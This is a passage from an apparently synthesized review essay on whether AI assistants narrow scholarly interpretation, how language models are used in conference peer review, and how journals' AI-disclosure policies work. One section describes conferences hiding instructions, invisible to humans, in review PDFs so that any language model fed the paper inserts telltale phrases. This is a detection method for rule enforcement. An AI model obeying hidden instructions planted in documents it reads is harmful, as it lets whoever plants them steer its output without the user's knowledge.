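A positive H means the scores moved closer together, and a negative H means they spread out. For cohesion, the simple request reduced the standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.22, so H = 1 − 0.22²/0.47² ≈ 0.78. The least cohesive third of essays rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07, while the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. Every group improved, and their averages ended up nearly equal. Few readers would object to this narrowing, because it came mainly from improving the least cohesive essays.

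Variance in depth of argument fell by 47% with the simple request and by 52% with the free rewrite, but rose by 89% when the request asked for a stronger argument and counterarguments. The range of scores for how many viewpoints an essay considered also widened or stayed about the same, which Inoshita and colleagues describe as diversification.

But a wider range of scores doesn't mean a wider range of views. If GPT-5 mini added the same counterargument to half the essays about the Electoral College, the viewpoint scores could spread out while the essays came to share more of their content. No students took part in the revisions, so despite the paper's title, the results concern texts and not anyone's thinking.

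### Pooling the experiments

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing people who used generative AI with people who worked without it, in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* AI made their ideas, designs and creative texts more alike, with a small average effect of 0.334 standard deviations, according to *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a shorter version of the analysis. If similarity scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random AI-assisted work would score higher than a random unaided one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

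The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Explaining the farmer's refusal is also a defined problem, which suggests that the effect could be stronger in interpretive argument than in free invention. But a historian has documents that may rule out the typical answer, which people suggesting transport improvements usually lack. Dolan reports that the effect also appeared in work outside the laboratory and in later tasks, but few studies covered either.

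Other work suggests that the narrowing is avoidable. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes AI-written fiction that varied more within each genre than human fiction did. Because a bare request for the first chapter of a literary novel tends to produce a generic one, the researchers used richer prompts that included author biographies. Chapters based on the same biography had an average similarity of 0.71, compared with about 0.6 across the whole collection, which means that much of the variety probably came from what the researchers supplied. A historian who gives a model a source such as a rent book also supplies material that most other requests lack.

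Scholars also have a professional reason to differ from one another, because journal editors want new arguments. In Jo and Raghavan's *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people rewarded for being different produced a more varied set of texts than people rewarded only for quality, although both groups could use AI. Participants paid a flat fee for an essay have no such incentive, so experiments with them may overstate how much scholars would converge.

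### The topics a field studies

A field can also narrow because its members choose fewer questions. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million natural-science papers published between 1980 and 2025. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, and identified 310,957 (0.75%) that used AI in the research. The researchers took samples of papers that did and did not use AI, computed an embedding of each paper, and measured how large an area the embeddings in each sample covered.

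Hao and colleagues found that, as a group, papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than papers that did not. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues infer that AI attracts scientists to popular problems with plenty of data, where they work in parallel without building on one another's results. Scientists still have good reason to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not.

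This study is often relevant to arguments about AI and science, but it provides little evidence about writing assistants. Most of the AI it covers is older machine learning for analysing data, such as image classifiers. A paper with a discussion section drafted by ChatGPT would count as a non-AI paper unless its title or abstract indicated that the research itself used AI. Because writing assistance has become so common in biomedicine, a model probably helped write many of the recent non-AI papers.

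The 4.63% is also a difference between two kinds of paper, so it doesn't show that science as a whole now covers a narrower range of topics. Papers that share a method share some vocabulary, so their embeddings could be closer together even if they study different topics. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and they left out history and the social sciences.

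Their explanation could still apply to history. A model can search a thousand digitised letters in an afternoon, but not letters that haven't been digitised. Historians who rely on it may therefore choose questions they can answer from digitised collections, whether or not the model affects how they interpret any particular letter.

### Counting readings of the same evidence

Similarity scores and topic maps are indirect measures of whether a field has fewer interpretations. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, measured this more directly by counting arguments. They collected 1,039 essays from 195 *New York Times* debates, each of which asked several invited writers the same question. Five models from different developers answered the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped, agreeing with each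 of two human annotators on 93% of a sample of pairs.

The researchers then calculated how often an argument was unique in its debate. Larger groups contain more chances for a match, so they compared samples of equal size. If a group has N arguments, and d of the others overlap with a given one, the chance that a sample of m containing that argument has no match for it is

C(N − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(N − 1, m − 1),

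where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if one of eight other writers makes the same argument, the chance in a sample of five is 35 ÷ 70, or one half. Averaged over all the arguments, this gave 65.3% for the human writers and 3.4% for the models.

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep the hygiene that prevents disease and stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same. Other human writers wrote about religious purification, or about how advertisers exploit social anxiety.

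The gap between 65.3% and 3.4% probably exaggerates the difference between people and models. Kim and colleagues reduced each model's essays to one representative argument per debate, which removed any unusual arguments. The newspaper also chose the human writers, and an editor putting together a debate has good reason to invite people who disagree.

Asking each model for a diverse set of essays raised the share of unique arguments to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. With this request, the five models together produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those made by just one person. An author who asks for alternatives will therefore probably get the common ones, but is more likely to miss an argument that only one colleague would have thought of. The models also produced many arguments that no human writer had made, and some of these may be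 good.

Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column on Canadian law, cites this study to argue that assistants could slow the development of the common law. Canadian judges may not delegate decisions to AI, but some use it to summarise facts or the relevant law, and a judge who starts from generated text may adopt its framing. The common law develops partly because judges reach their conclusions by different routes, so similar drafts could leave later courts with fewer lines of reasoning to build on. The column accepts that some uniformity is desirable and that precedent and professional norms already constrain judges, but argues that any convergence should reflect the legal community's values rather than a model's defaults. It offers no evidence that judgments have converged. One reader suggested checking whether judges now cite a smaller set of authorities than they did before AI drafting.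 The same test would be useful for historians' footnotes.

Kim and colleagues' count doesn't show whether assistants narrow interpretive scholarship. The writers had a question but no common body of evidence to interpret, and none of them used an assistant. Nobody seems to have counted how many distinct readings authors give the same documents with and without an assistant, so the claim that assistants narrow interpretation in scholarship is still extrapolated from short essays, creative tasks and text that models wrote alone.

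Researchers counting readings would also have to consider their quality, because losing an interpretation that misquotes the letter is an improvement. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) suggests that specialists could assess interpretations of literature by checking for errors such as invented evidence, judging how well the evidence supports the reading and how the reading treats alternatives, and rating its plausibility. Researchers could apply this method to historians' readings of the farmer's letter and count only the defensible ones. They should also list which readings disappeared, because *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) points out that a single diversity score hides this information.

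The essays that Inoshita and colleagues used would allow an easy first test of whether assistants narrow the range of arguments. All the students writing on a topic received the same source materials, and the original and revised versions already exist. Readers who didn't know which version they had could list each essay's reasons for keeping or abolishing the Electoral College. If reasons that only a few students gave were missing from the revisions, that would be direct evidence of the loss that critics fear, at least for school essays.

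## Peer review when reviewers and authors both use models

Peer review is the usual check on weak arguments. An editor sends a submission to a few experts, who advise on whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the work is worth publishing. But reviewers now use models as well. Most of the evidence about this comes from machine learning, where researchers publish mainly at large conferences that review full papers. One of these, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), makes its reviews public, so outsiders can study them.

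Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. The best-known figure for ICLR 2026, which collected about 75,000 reviews, comes from Emi (2025), *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*. Emi's company makes the detector that produced the figure.

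*Sem-Detect* (2026) compared its own detector with Pangram's on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's classed 24% of the reviews as fully generated and 32% as human text refined by a model, while the new detector put the shares at 5% and 61%. Nobody knows the true labels. Both results imply that a model had some part in more than half of the reviews, and they differ mostly in how many it wrote rather than refined.

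### Human and generated reviews of the same papers

Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers that each had one review Pangram classed as entirely human-written and one it classed as entirely AI-generated. Comparing two reviews of the same paper controls for the possibility that reviewers use models more often for certain kinds of paper. GPT-4o then labelled the strengths and weaknesses mentioned in each review.

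Generated reviews had an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for human reviews. The difference is 0.3 points, or about 7%, although it appears as "a full point higher" in the abstract and as 10% in the main text. If a paper has four reviews, replacing one human review with a generated one would raise its average score by less than 0.1 points, which could matter only for papers near the borderline.

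Human and generated reviews differ more in what they emphasize. Human reviews were 32% more likely than generated ones to praise clarity, 58% more likely to criticize it, and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. Generated reviews brought up reproducibility 136% more often than human ones did, and scalability 84% more often. These figures are relative. Only 17% of human reviews praised clarity, so probably about 12% or 13% of generated reviews did. A similar shift would matter more in history, where a referee spends much of the report on whether an argument is clear and worth making.

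Pairing the reviews controls for the paper but not for the reviewer. Someone who has a model write their review may be in a hurry or more generous, and might have given a higher score anyway. The detector's mistakes about which reviews are generated also affect the results. The scores don't depend on GPT-4o, since reviewers entered them, but the emphasis results do. If GPT-4o recognises "reproducibility" more easily in a list than in a paragraph, some of the difference in emphasis comes from formatting.

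ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a model and held them responsible for the content, but it did not ban AI-generated reviews outright. Generating a whole review could still break the rules, for example if the reviewer gave a confidential paper to a chatbot that might not keep it private. Abdulhai and colleagues overstate the policy when they write that ICLR forbade reviewers to generate reviews with AI, and they infer from this that reviewers had a strong incentive to hide it and be careful.

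Human scores matched ICLR's final decisions better than AI scores did. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with at least one human review and one AI review. Human scores ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores, counting ties as half. But according to ICLR's retrospective, area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews, had received a list of the reviews that two detectors flagged as entirely generated. If the chairs discounted those reviews, AI scores would match the decisions less well even if they were as sound as human scores. The gap was also much smaller, at 80% against 75%, for papers with at least two reviews of each kind, where averaging reduces the noise.

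### What a ban on models changed

A randomised experiment can test a rule without using a detector to sort the reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports one from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers. For a subset of papers and reviewers, the researchers randomly assigned one of two policies. One prohibited language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses or write the review (ICML, *LLM Policy*).

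The choice of policy barely affected acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other, and average scores differed by 0.01 points. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5–8% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better.

This is reassuring about the rule, but less so about the models, because many reviewers ignored the rule. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use. They often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. Pangram's detector classed 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy. If those figures are roughly right, the ban changed the way only about 15 in 100 reviews were written. A 0.3-point effect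 on each of those, like the gap at ICLR, would move the overall average by less than 0.05 points.

### Papers rewritten to sound more confident

*Style over Substance?* tested whether AI reviewers respond to the wording of a paper. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted and half rejected, with instructions to keep the scientific content. One version of each paper sounded confident and another hedged. For example, one hedged version changed "We therefore evaluate" to "We therefore attempt to assess". Six models then reviewed the versions separately. The table gives the results for the three commercial models, counting a paper as accepted if it scored above 4.5 out of 10.

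| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only hedged version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |

All six models favored the confident versions, by ratios from 1.3 to 7.0. Many of Gemini's reversals are probably noise, since its scores varied a lot even across repeated reviews of the same text.

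The confident versions were fairly close to the originals, while the hedged ones contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals. All six models scored the hedged versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. Authors seem to lose more by hedging heavily than they gain by adding "clearly". Stating limitations explicitly may have a different effect from using hedging verbs, since Liao and colleagues found that AI reviewers reward added qualifications.

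It is debatable whether this is a bias. The researchers treat the two versions as having the same content, but a paper that only "attempts" to assess something claims less than one that assesses it. A fair reviewer should lower the score when a hedge is unnecessary and raise it when the evidence is weak and the hedge is accurate. The study does not directly test whether the models do this, but it does compare accepted and rejected papers. Confident wording raised scores significantly in both groups for five of the six models, so the effect wasn't limited to the stronger papers.

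The same study is more encouraging for second-language authors. Claude Opus 5 also produced versions with the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native or non-native writers, and none of the six models significantly preferred either kind. The test could detect a preference, because GPT-5.5 favoured the native versions by 6.8 to 1 when told to weigh style heavily. However, the non-native versions contained no grammatical errors, so the result doesn't show how AI reviewers treat an unedited draft. Human reviewers may be less even-handed. *Style over Substance?* cites preliminary evidence from 2020 that they rated the same abstracts lower when the English sounded non-native.

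### Why polished prose is weaker evidence of quality

Reviewers have long treated good prose as a rough sign of careful work, because both take effort. Models let people produce good prose with little effort. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for the effect of this change in 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They scored the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, then checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

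More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among preprints with no sign of AI assistance, but with a lower chance among those a detector flagged as AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in the review scores of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

The result doesn't show that clear writing has lost its value, because long words and sentences don't necessarily make prose good. The researchers also followed preprints for at most 18 months, which is a short time to get published in law or history. Their detector probably missed authors who heavily edited the generated text, so the flagged group may contain many careless users. Dense prose may be a bad sign mainly in those users' papers.

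Kusumegi and colleagues also found that authors post more papers after adopting a model, with the largest gains among scholars with Asian names. This finding is shakier because they dated adoption from an author's first flagged paper. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) calculated how large a gain this method can show even when adopting a model has no effect.

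Suppose a detector flags each paper at random with probability p. In a month when an author posts n papers, the chance of at least one flag is

q(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.2, this is 20% for one paper and 49% for three, so authors tend to "adopt" in busy months. The month before adoption, which serves as the baseline, can't contain a flagged paper, so it is quieter than usual on average. If an author's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with a constant average, the baseline is only 1 − p times that average. Output then appears to rise by 1/(1 − p) − 1 = 25%, even though the author's average output hasn't changed.

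Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis on arXiv papers, replacing the AI detector with a check for the words "data", "paper" or "find". The apparent rise in output was about 45%, compared with 43% with the detector. They claim only that this method can't establish that models affect output, not that models have no effect.

The artefact could also affect the comparison between language groups, because it grows as more papers are flagged. When Renault and colleagues flagged a tenth of papers at random, output appeared to rise by about 17%, and when they flagged three-tenths, by about 55%. If the detector flags second-language authors more often, their apparent gain will be larger for that reason alone. The critique doesn't apply to the finding about complex writing, which doesn't depend on when an author adopted a model.

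### When assistance makes expertise easier to see

Better prose from everyone needn't make evaluation harder. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, describe the quality of a written pitch as

s = a + e + G·b + ε,

where a is effort, e is expertise, b is how much AI improves this person's pitch, and ε is noise. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. A reader sees only s and wants to know e. The average squared error of the reader's estimate is (1 − ρ²)σ², where σ² is the variance in expertise and ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch.

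AI can narrow or widen the gap between expert and novice pitches, depending on whose pitch it improves more. Suppose an expert writes a pitch worth 80 points and a novice writes one worth 50. If AI adds 5 points to the expert's pitch and 25 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10, and noise can easily hide it. But if the expert struggles with English and writes a pitch worth only 55, AI might add 25 points to it and 5 to the novice's, widening the gap from 5 points to 25.

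Cowgill and colleagues found both patterns in experiments where job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Overall, access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors about the writers' expertise by 4–9%, and evaluators wanted 6–9% more of other, costlier evidence, such as background checks. But evaluators judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when those writers had access, because ChatGPT helped the experts among them much more than the novices.

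A journal article gives a referee far more evidence than a pitch does, so these percentages don't apply to peer review. But the result suggests that a model could help a referee recognise a good historian who writes awkward English. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on prose will look to an author's reputation and institution instead, which could cancel much of that benefit.

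### Conference rules and hidden instructions

ICML enforced its ban in 2026 by hiding instructions in the PDFs it sent to reviewers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added text, invisible to human readers, that told a language model to include both in its review. The list yields more than 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer is very unlikely to write the right pair by accident. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every case.

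ICML caught 506 people using a model in 795 reviews after they had agreed not to. Many ICML reviewers are authors who must review in return for submitting, and the conference rejected 497 papers because 398 of these reviewers broke the agreement. The method detects phrases that a model adds to its answer when given the paper's PDF, so it works only if the reviewer gives the model the PDF and pastes in the answer without removing them. People also knew about the method for almost the entire review period. The flagged reviews made up about 1% of all reviews, but 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, so the method probably missed most of the use.

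NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, prohibited reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots in 2026 because this breaches confidentiality. For its separate track of opinion papers, it requires reviewers to commit to not writing reviews with AI at all. NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers to catch AI-written reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, found one and at first rejected the paper, thinking its authors had planted it. He argues that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support". A human could easily write "The claims of the paper", one of the telltale phrases at NeurIPS, so finding it in a review is weaker evidence of AI use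 than finding one of ICML's random pairs.

ICLR put more weight on the quality of the review. In November 2025 it said it would use detectors to find reviews worth checking, and would penalise reviewers for false claims or invented references. A later rule, in its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, requires anyone who uses a model to generate or edit part of a review to also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. A substantial mismatch between that assessment and the final review counts as misrepresentation.

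This resembles Fourie's advice that authors write their own account first, and it would let organisers see whether a model had changed a reviewer's judgement. With enough pairs, they could measure how often a firm objection became a mild one. The rule would be hard to enforce, since a reviewer can ask a model to write the "self-written" assessment too.

Outside machine learning, PREreview, a site where researchers publish reviews of preprints, also expects people to write their own reviews. In *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, Sansing (2026) says the site wants to make any use of AI visible without being punitive. Some reviewers had properly declared their AI use but were publishing several reviews very quickly, a problem that disclosure alone doesn't solve.

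Reviewers who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose seems mostly AI-generated, because they can't assume that the authors chose the claims and will defend them. The statement concedes that such prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were. The prose could look exactly the same whether a historian worked out an argument in Polish and had a model translate it or asked the model for a finished article.

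### Checking the claims instead of the prose

If prose is a poor guide, reviewers need to spend more time checking whether the evidence supports the claims. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest specialised "reviewer agents" that would verify claims and flag inconsistencies in the methods. There is some evidence that models can help. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper, while GPT-4, which is much weaker than today's models, could find certain flaws.

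The 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tried official AI reviews, using a system that could run code and search the web. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and chairs favoured the AI reviews over human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional and recorded opinions, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's objections were right. *Style over Substance?* also cites work in which AI reviewers did not reliably detect faulty reasoning, and recommends testing any such system on reworded versions of the same paper before a conference relies on it.

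Models can also comment on the review instead of the paper, after the reviewer has formed a judgement. Kim and colleagues cite a randomised study of more than 20,000 ICLR 2025 reviews in which 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and readers who didn't know which version they were reading found them more informative.

ICML's permissive policy lets reviewers use a model to polish their prose but not to identify a paper's weaknesses, though it might catch some they missed. The organisers' reason is that reviewers shouldn't delegate judgement. A reviewer who reads a model's list of weaknesses first may well stop looking for others, but writing an independent assessment before asking for the list would reduce that risk.

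Another limit is that an AI reviewer of a historical article usually sees only the evidence the author chose to quote. It could point out that two rent increases are thin support for a claim about the farmer's fear. But unless the journal asked the historian for the relevant pages of the rent book, it would miss the neighbour listed there who received money from America and paid the same rent as before.

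## What journals ask authors to disclose and whether it works

Referees can't see what an AI assistant did to an argument, so journals mostly rely on authors to disclose it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, or COPE (2023), which advises journals and publishers, adopted the basic rule less than three months after ChatGPT's release. Under this rule, an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work or declare a conflict of interest. Authors who use one in writing must report which tool they used and how, and they are responsible for the whole manuscript, including the parts the tool produced. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) takes much the same position in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section it added to its recommendations in January 2026.

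Neither body exempts language editing, but large publishers often have. Under Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, authors needn't declare basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation. They must declare translation and any "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization". In a short statement in the article, they name the tool, explain why they used it, and confirm that they reviewed the result and take responsibility for it. Elsevier also expects the manuscript to reflect the authors' own interpretation. According to Zhang's *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (2026), authors who used AI to interpret results as part of the research should describe this in reproducible detail in the methods section.

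Springer Nature also used to exempt AI copy editing from disclosure (*AI guidance for our researchers and communities*). It dropped the exemption in 2026 and now asks authors to declare such editing (*AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*). *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts uses of AI by risk. Polishing the language is green, or low risk. Uses that may influence "interpretation, framing, emphasis, or evaluative judgement" are amber, so authors may go ahead but must check the output and disclose the use. Presenting generated conclusions as human work is red, and forbidden.

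This is the clearest recognition of interpretive argument in the large publishers' rules covered here, but it has two weaknesses. Polishing counts as green only if it adds no new intellectual content, which an author can't know without comparing the original and polished versions. The guidance also lists separate principles under which authors shouldn't use AI to interpret data at all, which is hard to reconcile with an amber category for interpretive use.

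### Interpretation in humanities policies

Early American Studies' *AI Policy* (2026) comes closest to the stricter rules one might expect in the humanities, where the argument is most of what an article contributes. The journal generally discourages AI, partly because of its environmental risks. Authors who use it must declare the tool, the prompts, the purpose and the stage of the work, both on the submission form and in a citation at the relevant point in the article. Spelling and grammar checkers are exempt unless they generate substantive content. The journal lists the interpretation of evidence among its values and holds authors solely responsible for their interpretations. It may withdraw a manuscript for undisclosed AI use, even after accepting it.

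The citation is the most useful part of this, because a footnote on the sentence about the Irish farmer's pride would show readers which claim to question. But a citation works best for a single request to a chatbot. A historian who had discussed the letters with one for a month would struggle to say which sentences the conversation had affected.

The Open Library of Humanities, a non-profit publisher of open-access journals, is more permissive. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) lets authors use AI to improve their phrasing or translate their work, but not to generate their main argument "wholesale", or most of the text. Authors must declare three kinds of use to the editors: AI as a research method (for example, to find patterns across many works), simulations and synthetic data, and generated output that the article quotes. The journal doesn't have to publish the declaration.

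The policy mentions arguments and analyses but not interpretation, and it leaves unclear how to treat the many uses that fall between generating a whole argument and correcting a sentence. Suppose an assistant suggests that the farmer was proud, and the historian finds this convincing, looks for support and writes it up. The historian hasn't clearly broken a rule, and this isn't one of the three kinds of use that require a declaration.

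This seems to be partly deliberate. In *The Making of OLH's AI Policy*, Everett (2026), who wrote the policy, distinguishes knowingly using a model's output from following an AI suggestion to reframe some content or restructure an article. He wants authors to declare the former and treats minor editorial uses as having little bearing on originality. Some of the publisher's journal editors had wanted authors to disclose more. *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report* (Everett, 2026) records a request that authors declare any non-trivial help with "substantive arguments and analysis". Another response was that people now use AI so constantly that reporting every use would soon be like reporting every Google search. Both are reasonable, and they don't conflict, because a historian who can't list every search summary can still report that the article's central explanation came from a model.

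The Columbia University Department of History's *A.I. Policy* (2025), which covers graduate students, begins by describing historical work as scholars "directly encountering and interpreting primary sources". The department says students should not use generative AI to create any text they submit for coursework, exams or dissertations, because it regards writing as a mode of thinking. Every dissertation should include a statement that its author wrote it without using AI to create the text. Students who want to use AI for research or revision must discuss it with their advisers in advance and cite it.

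A ban on generated text stops students from having an assistant reword a claim, but they can still get the claim itself from one. A student could ask a model what the farmer's letter means and put the answer in her own words, and the sentence about creating text would still be true. The requirement to cite AI would cover this case if she considered the conversation research. The department also doesn't say whether correcting a second-language student's grammar counts as creating text.

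Historians may eventually get a common standard. In 2025 the American Historical Association set up a ten-member committee, with a two-year term, to propose guidelines on AI in research and publication. The committee's page doesn't yet list any. A separate committee wrote the teaching guidelines that the American Historical Association (2025) approved that July. These let a student ask AI to sharpen an essay's language without citing it, but only if the resulting changes are limited to grammar and syntax. A student who asks for additional points must cite the AI, and must check and adapt the points. The exemption depends on what the AI changed rather than what the student asked for. This is a better test than most publishers use, although it requires students to check what the AI changed.

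### Do the rules change what authors do?

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required disclosure, 27 banned AI, two allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

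To estimate how much AI-assisted text a group of papers contains, He and Bu compared the adjectives in their abstracts with the adjectives typical of human and generated writing. The method treats each word's observed share as a mixture,

observed share = (1 − α) × human share + α × AI share,

and finds the α that best fits all the adjectives together. For example, if a word made up 1% of adjectives in human abstracts, 5% in generated ones and 2% in this month's, that word alone would imply an α of 25%.

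The estimates rose steeply from 2023, and their growth did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy. Three other ways of detecting AI text gave similar trends. But the title is a harsh description of this result, because more than 99% of the journals with a policy allowed authors to use AI, so there was little reason to expect less of it there. He and Bu accept that such policies may be meant to regulate use, not to prevent it. They also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers in the data.

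Authors rarely disclose their use of AI. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, 76 disclosed using AI for writing, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but by then the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times the disclosure rate, or roughly 17%. If 17% of papers used AI, as He and Bu's own reading of the ratio implies, readers could learn almost nothing from the absence of a statement, because a paper without one was almost exactly as likely to have used AI as a paper picked at random.

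Two-thirds of the papers with a disclosure appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70% of the journals had a policy, so that is roughly the share one would expect if policies made no difference, though He and Bu see signs that policies may be encouraging openness. A proper comparison would need the share of papers, not journals, covered by a policy.

The 0.1% figure doesn't measure how many authors broke the rules. Some had only used AI to polish their language, which many journals exempted, and He and Bu's method can't separate polishing from generated arguments. Their figure also covers statements in the methods and acknowledgements, so it may miss disclosures under a separate heading, where Elsevier puts them.

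Disclosure at submission seems to be more common, though still rare. Awesome Capital's blog post *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors submitting to JAMA Network and BMJ journals disclosed using AI. At the JAMA journals, 68% of the disclosed uses were for correcting or refining language. These authors may have been reporting the help they found least embarrassing, or most of them may have wanted help mainly with language.

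A repository can restrict what it accepts instead of relying on authors to disclose their use of AI. In October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer-science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. It said language models had made such papers quick to write. These are the most interpretive genres in computer science, since their authors mostly argue about what other people's results mean. The rule also delays careful surveys that someone spent a year writing without AI, and it leaves the screening to journals and conferences, whose reviewers use language models too.

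### Why authors keep quiet

Weaver, Seghers and colleagues report in *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) that about a third of researchers in a 2026 survey said they had never disclosed their use of AI when publishing. Some may not have known they had to. He and Bu suggest that authors are unsure which uses they need to disclose, and that authors may also expect editors, referees and readers to think less of them.

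That expectation is probably correct. Weaver and colleagues report that disclosing generative AI use can reduce trust in scholarly work. He and Bu cite experiments by Schilke and Reimann, who found that disclosure erodes trust, and by Reif and colleagues, who found that people judge others more harshly for using AI. Neither team studied readers of history articles, so the size of the penalty among those readers is unknown.

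Readers who trust a paper less because it discloses AI use may be reasonable. A statement that an author "used ChatGPT to improve readability" could describe a few moved commas or an argument the author never examined, and a cautious reader will allow for the second possibility. Because the statement is so vague, an author who only moved commas loses trust that they would have kept by disclosing nothing.

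Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, is less sympathetic to authors who don't disclose their AI use. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, he compares nondisclosure to hiding a conflict of interest and objects to He and Bu calling it a "cautious approach", because he "would describe it as a lie". "Lie" seems right for an author who generated a discussion section and hid this from a journal that asked about AI use, but it is too harsh for one who thought her edits were exempt. Glynn himself criticises publishers for exempting "light editing" without clearly defining it, so they are partly to blame for such misunderstandings.

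### The edit an author doesn't notice

The main problem for interpretive argument is that an AI edit can change a conclusion without the author noticing, and even an honest author can't disclose a change they missed. Disclosure statements record which tool the author used and why, but an edit meant only to fix the grammar can still change a conclusion, as happened to the sceptical essay on self-driving cars.

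Suppose the historian asked a chatbot to improve the passage about the farmer. The table gives a plausible reading of whether the rules would require the historian to declare each change.

| Change by the assistant | Elsevier | Springer Nature | Early American Studies | Open Library of Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "suggest" corrected to "suggests" | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| "suggests" strengthened to "shows" | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
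| Fear of a higher rent replaced by pride | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

It is unclear whether Elsevier's rule covers the stronger verb, because that edit doesn't change the sentence's structure or organisation. It is also unclear whether Early American Studies would count a chatbot that corrects grammar as a grammar checker. The Open Library of Humanities would forbid the change to pride if it counted as a wholesale generated argument, but replacing one explanation probably doesn't.

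Springer Nature's rule applies to every case, but the historian could truthfully write the same statement for all three: "The author used an AI tool for copy editing." A reader would know that something may have changed, but not whether it was a single letter or the argument.

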